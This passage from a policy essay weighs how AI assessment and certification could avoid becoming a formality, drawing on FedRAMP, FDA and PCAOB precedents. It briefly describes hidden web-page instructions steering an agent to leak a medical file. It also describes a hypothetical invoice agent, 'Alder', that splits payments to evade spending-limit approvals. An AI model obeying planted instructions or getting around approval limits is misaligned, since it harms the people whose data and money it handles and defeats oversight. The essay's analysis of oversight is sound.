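Several AI products have a federal security certificate, but it covers the cloud service rather than the model. By early November 2026, FedRAMP had certified services including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini for Government and Perplexity, an AI search engine. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that Perplexity was the first under the new rules to earn Class C, roughly the old "moderate" level. ChatGPT had a pilot certification in the same class, and Gemini for Government had one in Class B, below it. Nearly 100 more products had started the process, including some from Anthropic.

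FedRAMP certifies the security of a cloud service. If a caseworker asks a certified chatbot to summarize a veteran's medical file, the certification covers safeguards such as encrypting the file, controlling who can open it and fixing known software flaws. It does not cover whether the summary is accurate or whether the model would help someone plan an attack.

The distinction is harder to maintain for AI agents. An outsider might hide instructions in a web page that lead an agent to send the veteran's file to a stranger. Encrypting the file in transit would not prevent this. An assessor who checked only the surrounding service could miss the leak because the model's behavior would have caused it.

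Buyers might easily read too much into the certificate. In its announcement, Perplexity promised "source-cited answers within its certified environment." The phrase is accurate, but a hurried reader could think the answers are certified too.

Agencies also adopted some of these products before FedRAMP had finished writing the rules. In the blog post that Will quotes, FedRAMP said that products with pilot certifications from before the Consolidated Rules for 2026 had "already seen wide-scale usage across government," but that it lacked the data to show this properly on its Marketplace. A pilot is a sensible way to try out new rules, and these products went through a review before agencies relied on the certificates. But if a product cannot meet the final rules, FedRAMP will have to decide whether to withdraw its certificate, without good figures on how many agencies that would affect.

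### Which causes are already present

The old problem that has most clearly reappeared is that assessed companies pay their assessors. The accord and the Illinois law both rely on this arrangement, and Anthropic has already begun paying Accenture. Assessed companies do not pay for the EU's evaluations or the US government's own tests.

Assessors also lack evidence, both because developers withhold some and because nobody fully understands the models. The incidents that preceded the accord show how much outsiders depend on what companies tell them. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, the computer scientist Thorsten Holz writes that the companies deserve credit for disclosing the incidents, but that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. The Illinois and EU rules on access should reduce the withholding of evidence, but they can do little about the limited understanding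 of the models.

Nearly all AI models are used before approval, since most need none. It is too early to tell whether this will make regulators as reluctant to act as FedRAMP was. Many customers can switch to another company's model more easily than a department can move its email, and developers replace their own models so often that customers are used to change. But a business that has built its software and procedures around one model may find switching much harder. The risk of lock-in will probably grow as companies hand over more work to AI agents.

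Reliance on earlier reviews has begun in a milder form. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes "confirmatory" assessments, in which an outsider checks how a developer did its own assessment and whether its conclusions are well supported. This can catch careless reasoning, but it is weaker than applying independent methods, because the outsider may also miss a danger that the developer never thought to test for. The forum's guidance also lets developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them. In Illinois, developers will be able to satisfy the act by meeting equivalent federal requirements, if the state designates any. That would avoid duplicate audits, but it would also make the state dependent on the quality of the federal ones.

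The American arrangements do not include approval by resemblance. Europe makes limited use of it in a voluntary code of practice that helps developers show they comply with the AI Act. The code calls for independent evaluators to test developers' most capable models, but exempts a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The exemption could avoid pointless testing when a developer releases a smaller version of a well-tested model, but it carries the same risk of gradual drift as approving a series of surgical meshes, each for its resemblance to an earlier one.

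No one certifies AI models yet, so nobody can judge whether approvals are rubber-stamped. The more immediate danger is that people will mistake an audit for an approval. A company that hires an auditor by December 31 can say so on January 1, before the auditor has found anything. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behavior by themselves. Without requirements such as measurement standards and a duty to fix deficiencies, she said, evaluations could become "a checkbox exercise."

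### The June 2026 withdrawal

A government can act against a leading AI product. On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary testing, his administration barred foreign governments, companies and individuals from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic cut off all its customers to comply, according to JBizNews' *The Skeptic Anthropic Hired to Break Its AI Now Helps Calm Washington*. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) recounts that the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, and that both models returned on July 1.

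The government thus interrupted a major company's newest products for 19 days, while FedRAMP took more than four years to decide about GCC High and then approved it. But the June case is a poor test of lock-in, because customers had had little time to become dependent on the two models and could switch to older or rival ones.

The Fable 5 case is also weak evidence that governments will refuse a product when the evidence requires it. The administration's case included a report on how experts had got around the model's safeguards. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity executive who said the company was not paying her. In a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2026) quotes, she said the report described "the model working as intended" for defensive security work. She is one expert, Anthropic chose to consult her, and officials may have had evidence that she did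 not see, so the public cannot tell who was right.

There was also no agreed standard for the models to fail, because the White House did not finish its testing framework until August. In *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Hendrix (2026) described the order as further evidence that the country needs a more stable regulatory system. The models' return is just as hard to interpret, because Anthropic may have changed something, officials may have reconsidered the report, or the company's lobbying may have worked.

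Officials can ignore the evidence when they refuse a system, just as they can when they approve one. If they would have blocked these models on a weaker report, or left another company's models alone despite a stronger one, the order is little evidence of how dangerous the models were. Officials also claimed to have found a fault, which differs from the reason FedRAMP's reviewers had for refusing. No government is publicly known to have held back an AI model because its assessors could not tell whether the model was safe.

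## Design features that could keep AI assessments from becoming a formality

FedRAMP's reviewers could write that they were unable to judge GCC High, but there was no rule for what had to happen next. A future certifier of AI models will face the same problem unless its rules specify in advance what must happen when evidence is missing.

### A verdict of "could not assess"

The certifier could add a third formal result, "could not assess", alongside "pass" and "fail". This result would carry a fixed consequence, such as a ban on taking new customers until the developer supplies the evidence. The certifier would then find it harder to approve a system it was unsure about when refusal had become awkward.

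Financial auditing suggests that the consequences of an assessment matter more than its wording. A disclaimer of opinion keeps a company from selling shares to the American public but has had few consequences for the Defense Department. The two differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Such a rule would hold back some sound models whose developers keep poor records. It could also hold back every model, because nobody fully understands any of them, so an honest assessor might never be able to pass one. To avoid this, the certifier would have to separate evidence that a developer won't supply from questions that nobody knows how to answer. A developer that withholds test logs can end the ban by handing them over. If no known method can show how a model behaves when it doesn't detect a test, the certifier has to decide and state how much of that uncertainty to accept.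 The AI Assurance Levels would help, since they show readers what an assessor took on trust.

### An evidence list

A certifier can fairly penalize a developer for missing records only if the developer knew which records to supply. The certifier would therefore publish a list of required records, the developer and the assessor would agree on how it applied to the model, and the assessment would start once the file was complete. The FDA screens 510(k) submissions in a similar way.

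Brundage and colleagues catalog the kinds of access an assessor might need, from the logs of working systems to board minutes. This could serve as a first draft of a list of the access assessors are guaranteed. The list should also include a version of the model that stays fixed during the assessment. Brundage and colleagues report that some providers have updated a model during an assessment, which invalidated earlier results, or switched to a weaker version without notice when their systems were overloaded.

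Developers may prepare only what is on the list of required evidence and neglect everything else. Assessors need the right to ask for more when a record raises a new question, although each extra request makes developers less certain of what they must provide. The certifier could settle disputes over these requests within a few days.

Whoever writes the list also decides what gets assessed. Brundage and colleagues propose broad audits of the few companies that develop frontier models, covering misuse, unintended behavior, information security and social harms such as addiction. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) is also concerned with simple AI systems that have one use. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than it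 protects the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

A companion paper, CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, adds that tests that measure what assessors want to measure are notoriously difficult to build, a problem that a complete file would not solve. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), CDT also notes that most industry proposals target catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights. To address both, a list would need to cover how a model treats different groups of people in the places where customers use it, as well as whether it can help build a weapon.

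### A deadline for incomplete files

If the file were still incomplete after 180 days, the application would lapse and the developer would have to start again. This would prevent a review from staying open for years while the product gains users, as happened with GCC High. The FDA uses the same deadline, which shows that it is workable, though not that it makes devices safer.

Small developers would find the deadline hardest to meet. It could also hurt the assessor if a developer delivered thousands of documents on the last day and expected a quick answer. Brundage and colleagues report that assessors of AI models rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days. The deadline should therefore apply to the developer, and the assessor should have a guaranteed minimum period to review the file once it is complete.

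### Results that expire

Suppose a developer changes its model or the software around it every week, and each change has a 2 percent chance of making an assessor's finding untrue. After six months, the chance that the finding no longer holds is about 41 percent.

This is why Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse when their conditions change. Assessors would review slow-changing matters, such as a company's safety culture, at intervals, and would review new releases or serious incidents as they occur. Desai describes a new service from an accountants' professional body and an AI insurance company that already retests AI agents every quarter. But there is little direct evidence that letting findings expire improves safety, and the case for it rests mostly on how fast models change.

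It is hard to decide which changes to a model are material. A developer that reports its own changes has a reason to call them minor, and an assessor who investigated every change could not keep up. Software can detect through the public interface that a model has changed, but not whether the change matters. A workable rule might list a few changes that always count as material, such as further training, the removal of a safeguard, or new access to email or payments. It could also require comparing each version's test scores with those of a fixed earlier version, which would catch gradual drift.

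As with expiring device clearances, the certifier may also simply renew a finding on a model that customers depend on.

### Published limits and disagreements

FedRAMP's assessors reportedly shared their doubts about GCC High only in private, so agencies reading the official report could not take them into account. CDT (2025) recommends that assessors disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they examined. They should also list the evidence they asked for but did not get.

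The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a group of organizations that assess AI, asks companies to let assessors publish their findings and explain where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. Companies could redact material for reasons such as security and privacy, but only temporarily. More than 100 people signed it, including Brundage and CDT's Miranda Bogen in a personal capacity.

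The letter also asks for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits. Boeing's experience suggests that evaluators need it. Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys of the Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf, in which 29 percent feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. METR's public criticism of Anthropic is the best evidence that disclosure can inform readers even when much of the proof stays secret.

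Published audits can also be hard to find. New York's hiring law requires employers to post their audits, but in Consumer Reports' *New Research*, students trained to search for them found the work slow and frustrating. Some audits were in website footers, others in drop-down menus or downloadable files. A single public register would fix that. Publishing a weakness could still help an attacker, which is a good reason to delay some details until the developer has fixed it.

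### Caps on use before the verdict

A certifier may ignore its own deadline if hundreds of businesses already depend on the model. It could prevent this by limiting the developer to a few customers, or to low-risk uses, until the assessment ends.

The earlier model of cloud certification shows how a cap on adoption could work. Suppose 20 businesses want an AI model. The certifier counts the benefit of refusing as $8 million for each business, half its true value. Refusal costs $10 million for a business that has adopted the model and $1 million for one that has not. If all 20 have adopted it, the certifier weighs $160 million in benefits from refusing against $200 million in costs, and approves. If only 3 have adopted it, the cost falls to $47 million and the certifier refuses. In this example, any cap of 15 or fewer businesses would lead the certifier to refuse.

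Nobody has tested such a cap on AI models. The FDA decides before a new device goes on sale, and its contrast with FedRAMP supports a cap, but the two certifiers also differ in their powers, budgets and products.

A cap delays the benefits of good models and reduces what people can learn from ordinary use. It also favors rich companies, which can afford to wait, so it could become one of the "regulatory moats" against new competitors that CDT warns about. It would not limit what a developer does with the model internally. If it applied only to some developers, customers could switch to a rival that nobody had assessed.

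### Exit plans

An exit plan, which gives each early customer a way to return to its old procedure or switch to another model, would make refusal cheaper even after customers had adopted the model. Suppose the plan costs $500,000 per customer and cuts the cost of leaving from $10 million to $3 million. Refusal would then cost $60 million even if all 20 businesses had adopted the model, well below the $160 million benefit that the certifier counts. The plan saves $7 million if the customer has to leave, so it is worth its cost when the chance of refusal is above about 7 percent.

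The nearest precedent is Google's withdrawal of trust from Symantec's certificates. Withdrawal was possible because the certificates were easy to replace, but the case does not show that a certifier can make replacement easy by requiring customers to plan for it. Customers might write plans that would not work, so the certifier would have to make them switch for a day as a test. They might also all plan to move to the same rival, which could lack the capacity to serve them.

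### Assigning and paying the assessor

If an outside body chose the assessor, developers could not shop for a lenient one, and an assessor would not lose future work by writing a critical report. The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for this. It combined random assignment with central payment, repeat measurements and later a bonus for accuracy, so it cannot show how much assignment would achieve alone.

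The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a federal body that would accredit AI auditors, assign them to audits and collect the fees that pay for the audits. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that many assessors are small enough to depend on the companies they assess, and proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund instead of paying assessors directly.

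Brundage and colleagues consider having insurers, regulators, business customers or an industry levy pay for assessments, but find too little evidence to recommend one. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention, because insurers profit from measuring risk accurately. That reasoning is weaker for catastrophes, since an insurer has little reason to worry about damage beyond the limit of its policy.

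A levy need not be a serious burden. If developers had a combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.1 percent would raise $100 million a year. But the Federation's scheme would be opt-in, and a developer that disliked its results could leave. The people running the fund would then fear losing clients, as a single assessor does now. A compulsory levy would avoid this but would require legislation.

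### Random repeat assessments

Repeat assessments raise the chance that someone will notice a lenient report. In the earlier example of an opaque system, honesty cost the assessor an expected $600,000 in lost business, while leniency carried an expected penalty of only $60,000. Suppose a second team repeats one assessment in five and catches 80 percent of omissions. The chance of discovery rises from 2 percent to about 18 percent. If the certifier still punishes only 30 percent of the assessors it catches, the expected penalty rises to $530,000, still less than the business lost by being honest. If it punishes 60 percent, the expected penalty rises to $1.06 million, which exceeds that loss.

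New York's hiring audits show that a second review can find possible violations the first one missed. The city's consumer agency reviewed 32 companies and found very little noncompliance. The state comptroller's office then identified 17 potential violations, some involving the quality of the audits and the independence of the auditors, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The agency mostly waited for complaints, although it can impose fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

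As with cloud services, repeat checks would work best on narrow questions. Because small differences in method or version can change the results, the second team could rerun specific tests on a frozen version of the model. It could also check whether the first report described the records accurately.

### Cooling-off periods

An assessor who hopes to work for a developer may avoid offending it, no matter who pays for the assessment. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period for people who move between industry and auditing, in either direction.

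The AI Evaluator Forum has an independence standard, AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. An assessor could be negotiating a job with a developer while judging its model. An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), describes how staff and funders connect many of the forum's members to one another and to the industry. These connections do not show that any assessment was wrong, but they suggest that individual disclosures would miss part of the problem.

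No study cited by either side measures whether cooling-off periods improve AI assessments. Their drawback is clearer, because former employees are often the people who best understand a developer's systems. A rule could bar them from assessing their former or prospective employer for two years but let them assess its rivals, although they might be too severe on those rivals. Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 cannot stop companies from using future access to pressure assessors. A cooling-off period wouldn't stop this either, but having an outside body assign the assessors would, provided that the developer had to admit whoever the body sent.

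### What inspections of financial auditors have achieved

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets. Congress created it in 2002, after Enron's collapse, to replace a system in which audit firms reviewed one another. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the board.

Inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) choose some of a firm's audits and examine the files. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), an article on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog, explains that the board inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and has to publish a report each time. The most widely watched kind of finding is that a firm lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion when it signed. An inspector of AI assessors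 could also check whether they had sufficient evidence for their opinions, without having to establish whether the model was dangerous.

One of the better studies, *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compares foreign auditors of US-listed companies. Some governments barred the PCAOB from inspecting their auditors.

Auditors subject to inspection warned more often than other auditors that a client might not survive, and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients' profits also showed fewer signs of manipulation. The two groups had not differed noticeably before inspections began, which makes it less likely that the inspected auditors were already better.

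*Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* uses the fact that inspections began to affect different companies at different times. After inspections began to affect a company, its share price responded more strongly to unexpected profits or losses, which suggests that investors had more faith in the figures, though that faith could have been misplaced. *The effect of PCAOB inspections on Big 4 audit quality* (Carcello, Hollingsworth and Mastrolia, 2011) examines abnormal accruals, which are accounting adjustments that a company's ordinary business doesn't explain. These fell after the first inspection of the four largest audit firms and again after the second, but other reforms from the same period could also have contributed.

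The inspection reports also seem to contain real information. Zhang and Gunny's *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* found that when a smaller firm's report identified serious deficiencies, its clients were more likely to have to correct their accounts. An earlier study with the same title found no evidence that the old peer reviews could distinguish good auditors from bad ones. That second finding counts against Musk's proposal that AI companies test one another's models, and against leaving the AI Evaluator Forum's members to police themselves.

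Inspection has drawbacks. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* suggests that clients of firms inspected every year may get better audits but also pay significantly higher fees. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* describes earlier research in which auditors said in interviews that inspectors often penalized reasonable differences in judgment. That complaint would be more common in AI, where assessors have fewer settled standards.

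Inspectors found insufficient evidence in 26 percent of the Big Four audits they examined in 2022 and 2023, 20 percent in 2024 and only 8 percent in 2025. The CLS Blue Sky Blog article calculates that the latest drop had about a 1 in 14,000 chance of being random, but this doesn't show whether the audits improved or the inspectors became more lenient. Under the Trump administration, the SEC replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. The article suggests that the inspectors became more lenient, but acknowledges that this is speculation because the law keeps the process confidential.

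Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit for AI auditors, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. The European think tank interface would have the EU's AI Office accredit and oversee assessors. CDT's warnings about capture apply to either body. It would help to publish how often the inspectors' draft findings changed before release, and who asked for the changes.

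### An imaginary assessment, run twice

Suppose a developer called Alder sells an AI agent that pays invoices for businesses. Alder says the agent never gets around a customer's spending limits. But about once in every 2,000 payments, it splits a large invoice into smaller ones that need no approval. Alder has used the agent for 20,000 of its own payments, and the logs show about ten such cases. Alder withholds the logs, saying they contain confidential information about suppliers.

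Twenty businesses want the agent, and the costs and benefits are the same as in the example of caps and exit plans.

| Time | Without the features | With the features |
|---|---|---|
| January | Alder hires an assessor and starts selling the agent. | An outside body assigns the assessor. The evidence list includes the logs. Three businesses may use the agent, each with a tested exit plan. |
| Two weeks later | The assessor asks for the logs, and Alder promises to look into it. | The certifier marks the file incomplete, so the assessment does not start. |
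| July | The assessor runs 500 test payments, sees no violation and writes a favorable report. All 20 businesses now use the agent. | The 180 days run out. Alder must supply the logs or let its application lapse. |
| December | Reviewers say they cannot judge the agent without the logs. The certifier approves it on condition that Alder supplies them later. | The agent has passed after a repair, or the three businesses have left. |

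The 500 tests had a 78 percent chance of missing the problem, so an honest assessor could have written the favorable report. In December the certifier compared $160 million in counted benefits from refusing certification with $200 million in costs, and approved the system.

The two histories differ from January onward, but the outcome changes in July. If Alder supplies the logs, the assessor finds the split payments, Alder repairs the agent, and the assessor tests the repair. If Alder refuses, the result is "could not assess." Refusal costs only $26 million in total, because three businesses can leave for $3 million each and the other 17 can choose something else for $1 million each.

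Removing features one at a time shows which matter here. Without the cap and the exit plans, all 20 businesses could be using the agent by July, and the certifier would be tempted to extend the deadline. Without the evidence list, Alder could argue for months that the logs were unnecessary. If the only change were an assigned assessor, the missing logs might appear more prominently in the report, but the certifier would still approve the agent. FedRAMP's reviewers were independent of Microsoft and said plainly what they lacked, but GCC High still got its authorization.

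The example favors strict rules because the logs contained a fault. If they had been clean, and Alder had withheld them only to protect its suppliers, businesses would have lost a useful agent for no benefit. Letting the assessor read the logs at Alder's offices would make that less likely.

### Whether these features are practical

Random assignment requires qualified assessors, and there are very few. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on assessing the safety of frontier models. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) calls AI assurance fragmented and largely ad hoc, and Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that other assurance professions took decades to develop. Demand can increase the number of assessors, as it did for product-testing laboratories, but not by next year. In the meantime, an outside body, rather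 than the developer, can choose between two qualified teams or even assign the only one. Repeat assessments would need the same people, so certifiers might at first limit them to the models with the most serious risks.

Assessments may also be slower than releases. If a developer replaces its model every 13 weeks and an assessment takes 11, the result describes the newest model for only two weeks. Assessors can gain time by starting before release and by examining a company's procedures separately from each model. Some assessments will still take longer than a developer wants to wait, and a certifier that always gives way to the release schedule has no real power to refuse certification.

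More assessors and repeat checks mean more people who could leak a model's secrets. The AI Evaluator Forum wants assessors to have the same access as highly privileged employees, which would make each assessor a valuable target for spies. Teams that repeat a check could work in the developer's offices and see only the records they need. Limiting their access this way would reduce the risk of leaks, but it would also make it harder for them to notice something they weren't looking for.

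Officials could misuse the power to refuse approval, for instance to punish a company that criticized the president. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models shows how little the public may learn about the reasons. Brundage and colleagues argue that private auditors make politically motivated investigations less likely because they spread authority more widely. The Federation of American Scientists adds that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. A published evidence list and a fixed consequence would limit officials' discretion both to refuse and to approve. The developer should also have a right to see the findings, correct factual errors and appeal to a court. None of these safeguards would help much if officials controlled what went on the list.

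Developers can opt out of a voluntary scheme, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to do so. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that New York's law leaves outside assessment almost entirely to developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest making audits a condition of government contracts to attract companies that want federal customers, but they acknowledge that full participation in consumer product testing has often required a legal mandate. Desai warns that assessments too expensive for small companies would leave gaps, so a mandate would need lighter requirements for less capable models.

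### The features ranked

This ranking, from strongest to weakest evidence, is a judgment about how well the evidence isolates an effect and how closely the setting resembles AI assessment.

| Feature | Best evidence | Does it address use before approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assignment, common payment and random repeat checks | A randomized experiment that tested them together | No |
| A body that inspects assessors | Several studies of the PCAOB, none randomized | No |
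| Evidence list and deadline | Long use by the FDA, without proof of better safety | Partly, by shortening the review |
| "Could not assess" with a fixed consequence | The contrast between companies and the Defense Department | Only if the consequence limits use |
| Published limits and dissent | METR's reports on Anthropic | Partly, by warning customers |
| Caps on early use | The contrast between the FDA and FedRAMP | Yes |
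| Exit plans | Google's gradual withdrawal of trust from Symantec | Yes, by making refusal cheaper |
| Expiry after material changes | The speed at which models change | No |
| Cooling-off periods | Mainly reasoning about incentives | No |

The features with the best evidence improve what assessors report, but do little about customers who already depend on a model. Caps and exit plans address that problem directly, but neither has been properly tested. Exit plans would be fairly easy to study because developers often replace their models. A certifier could require plans from a randomly chosen half of early customers, then compare what each half spent on switching when the developer next retired a model.
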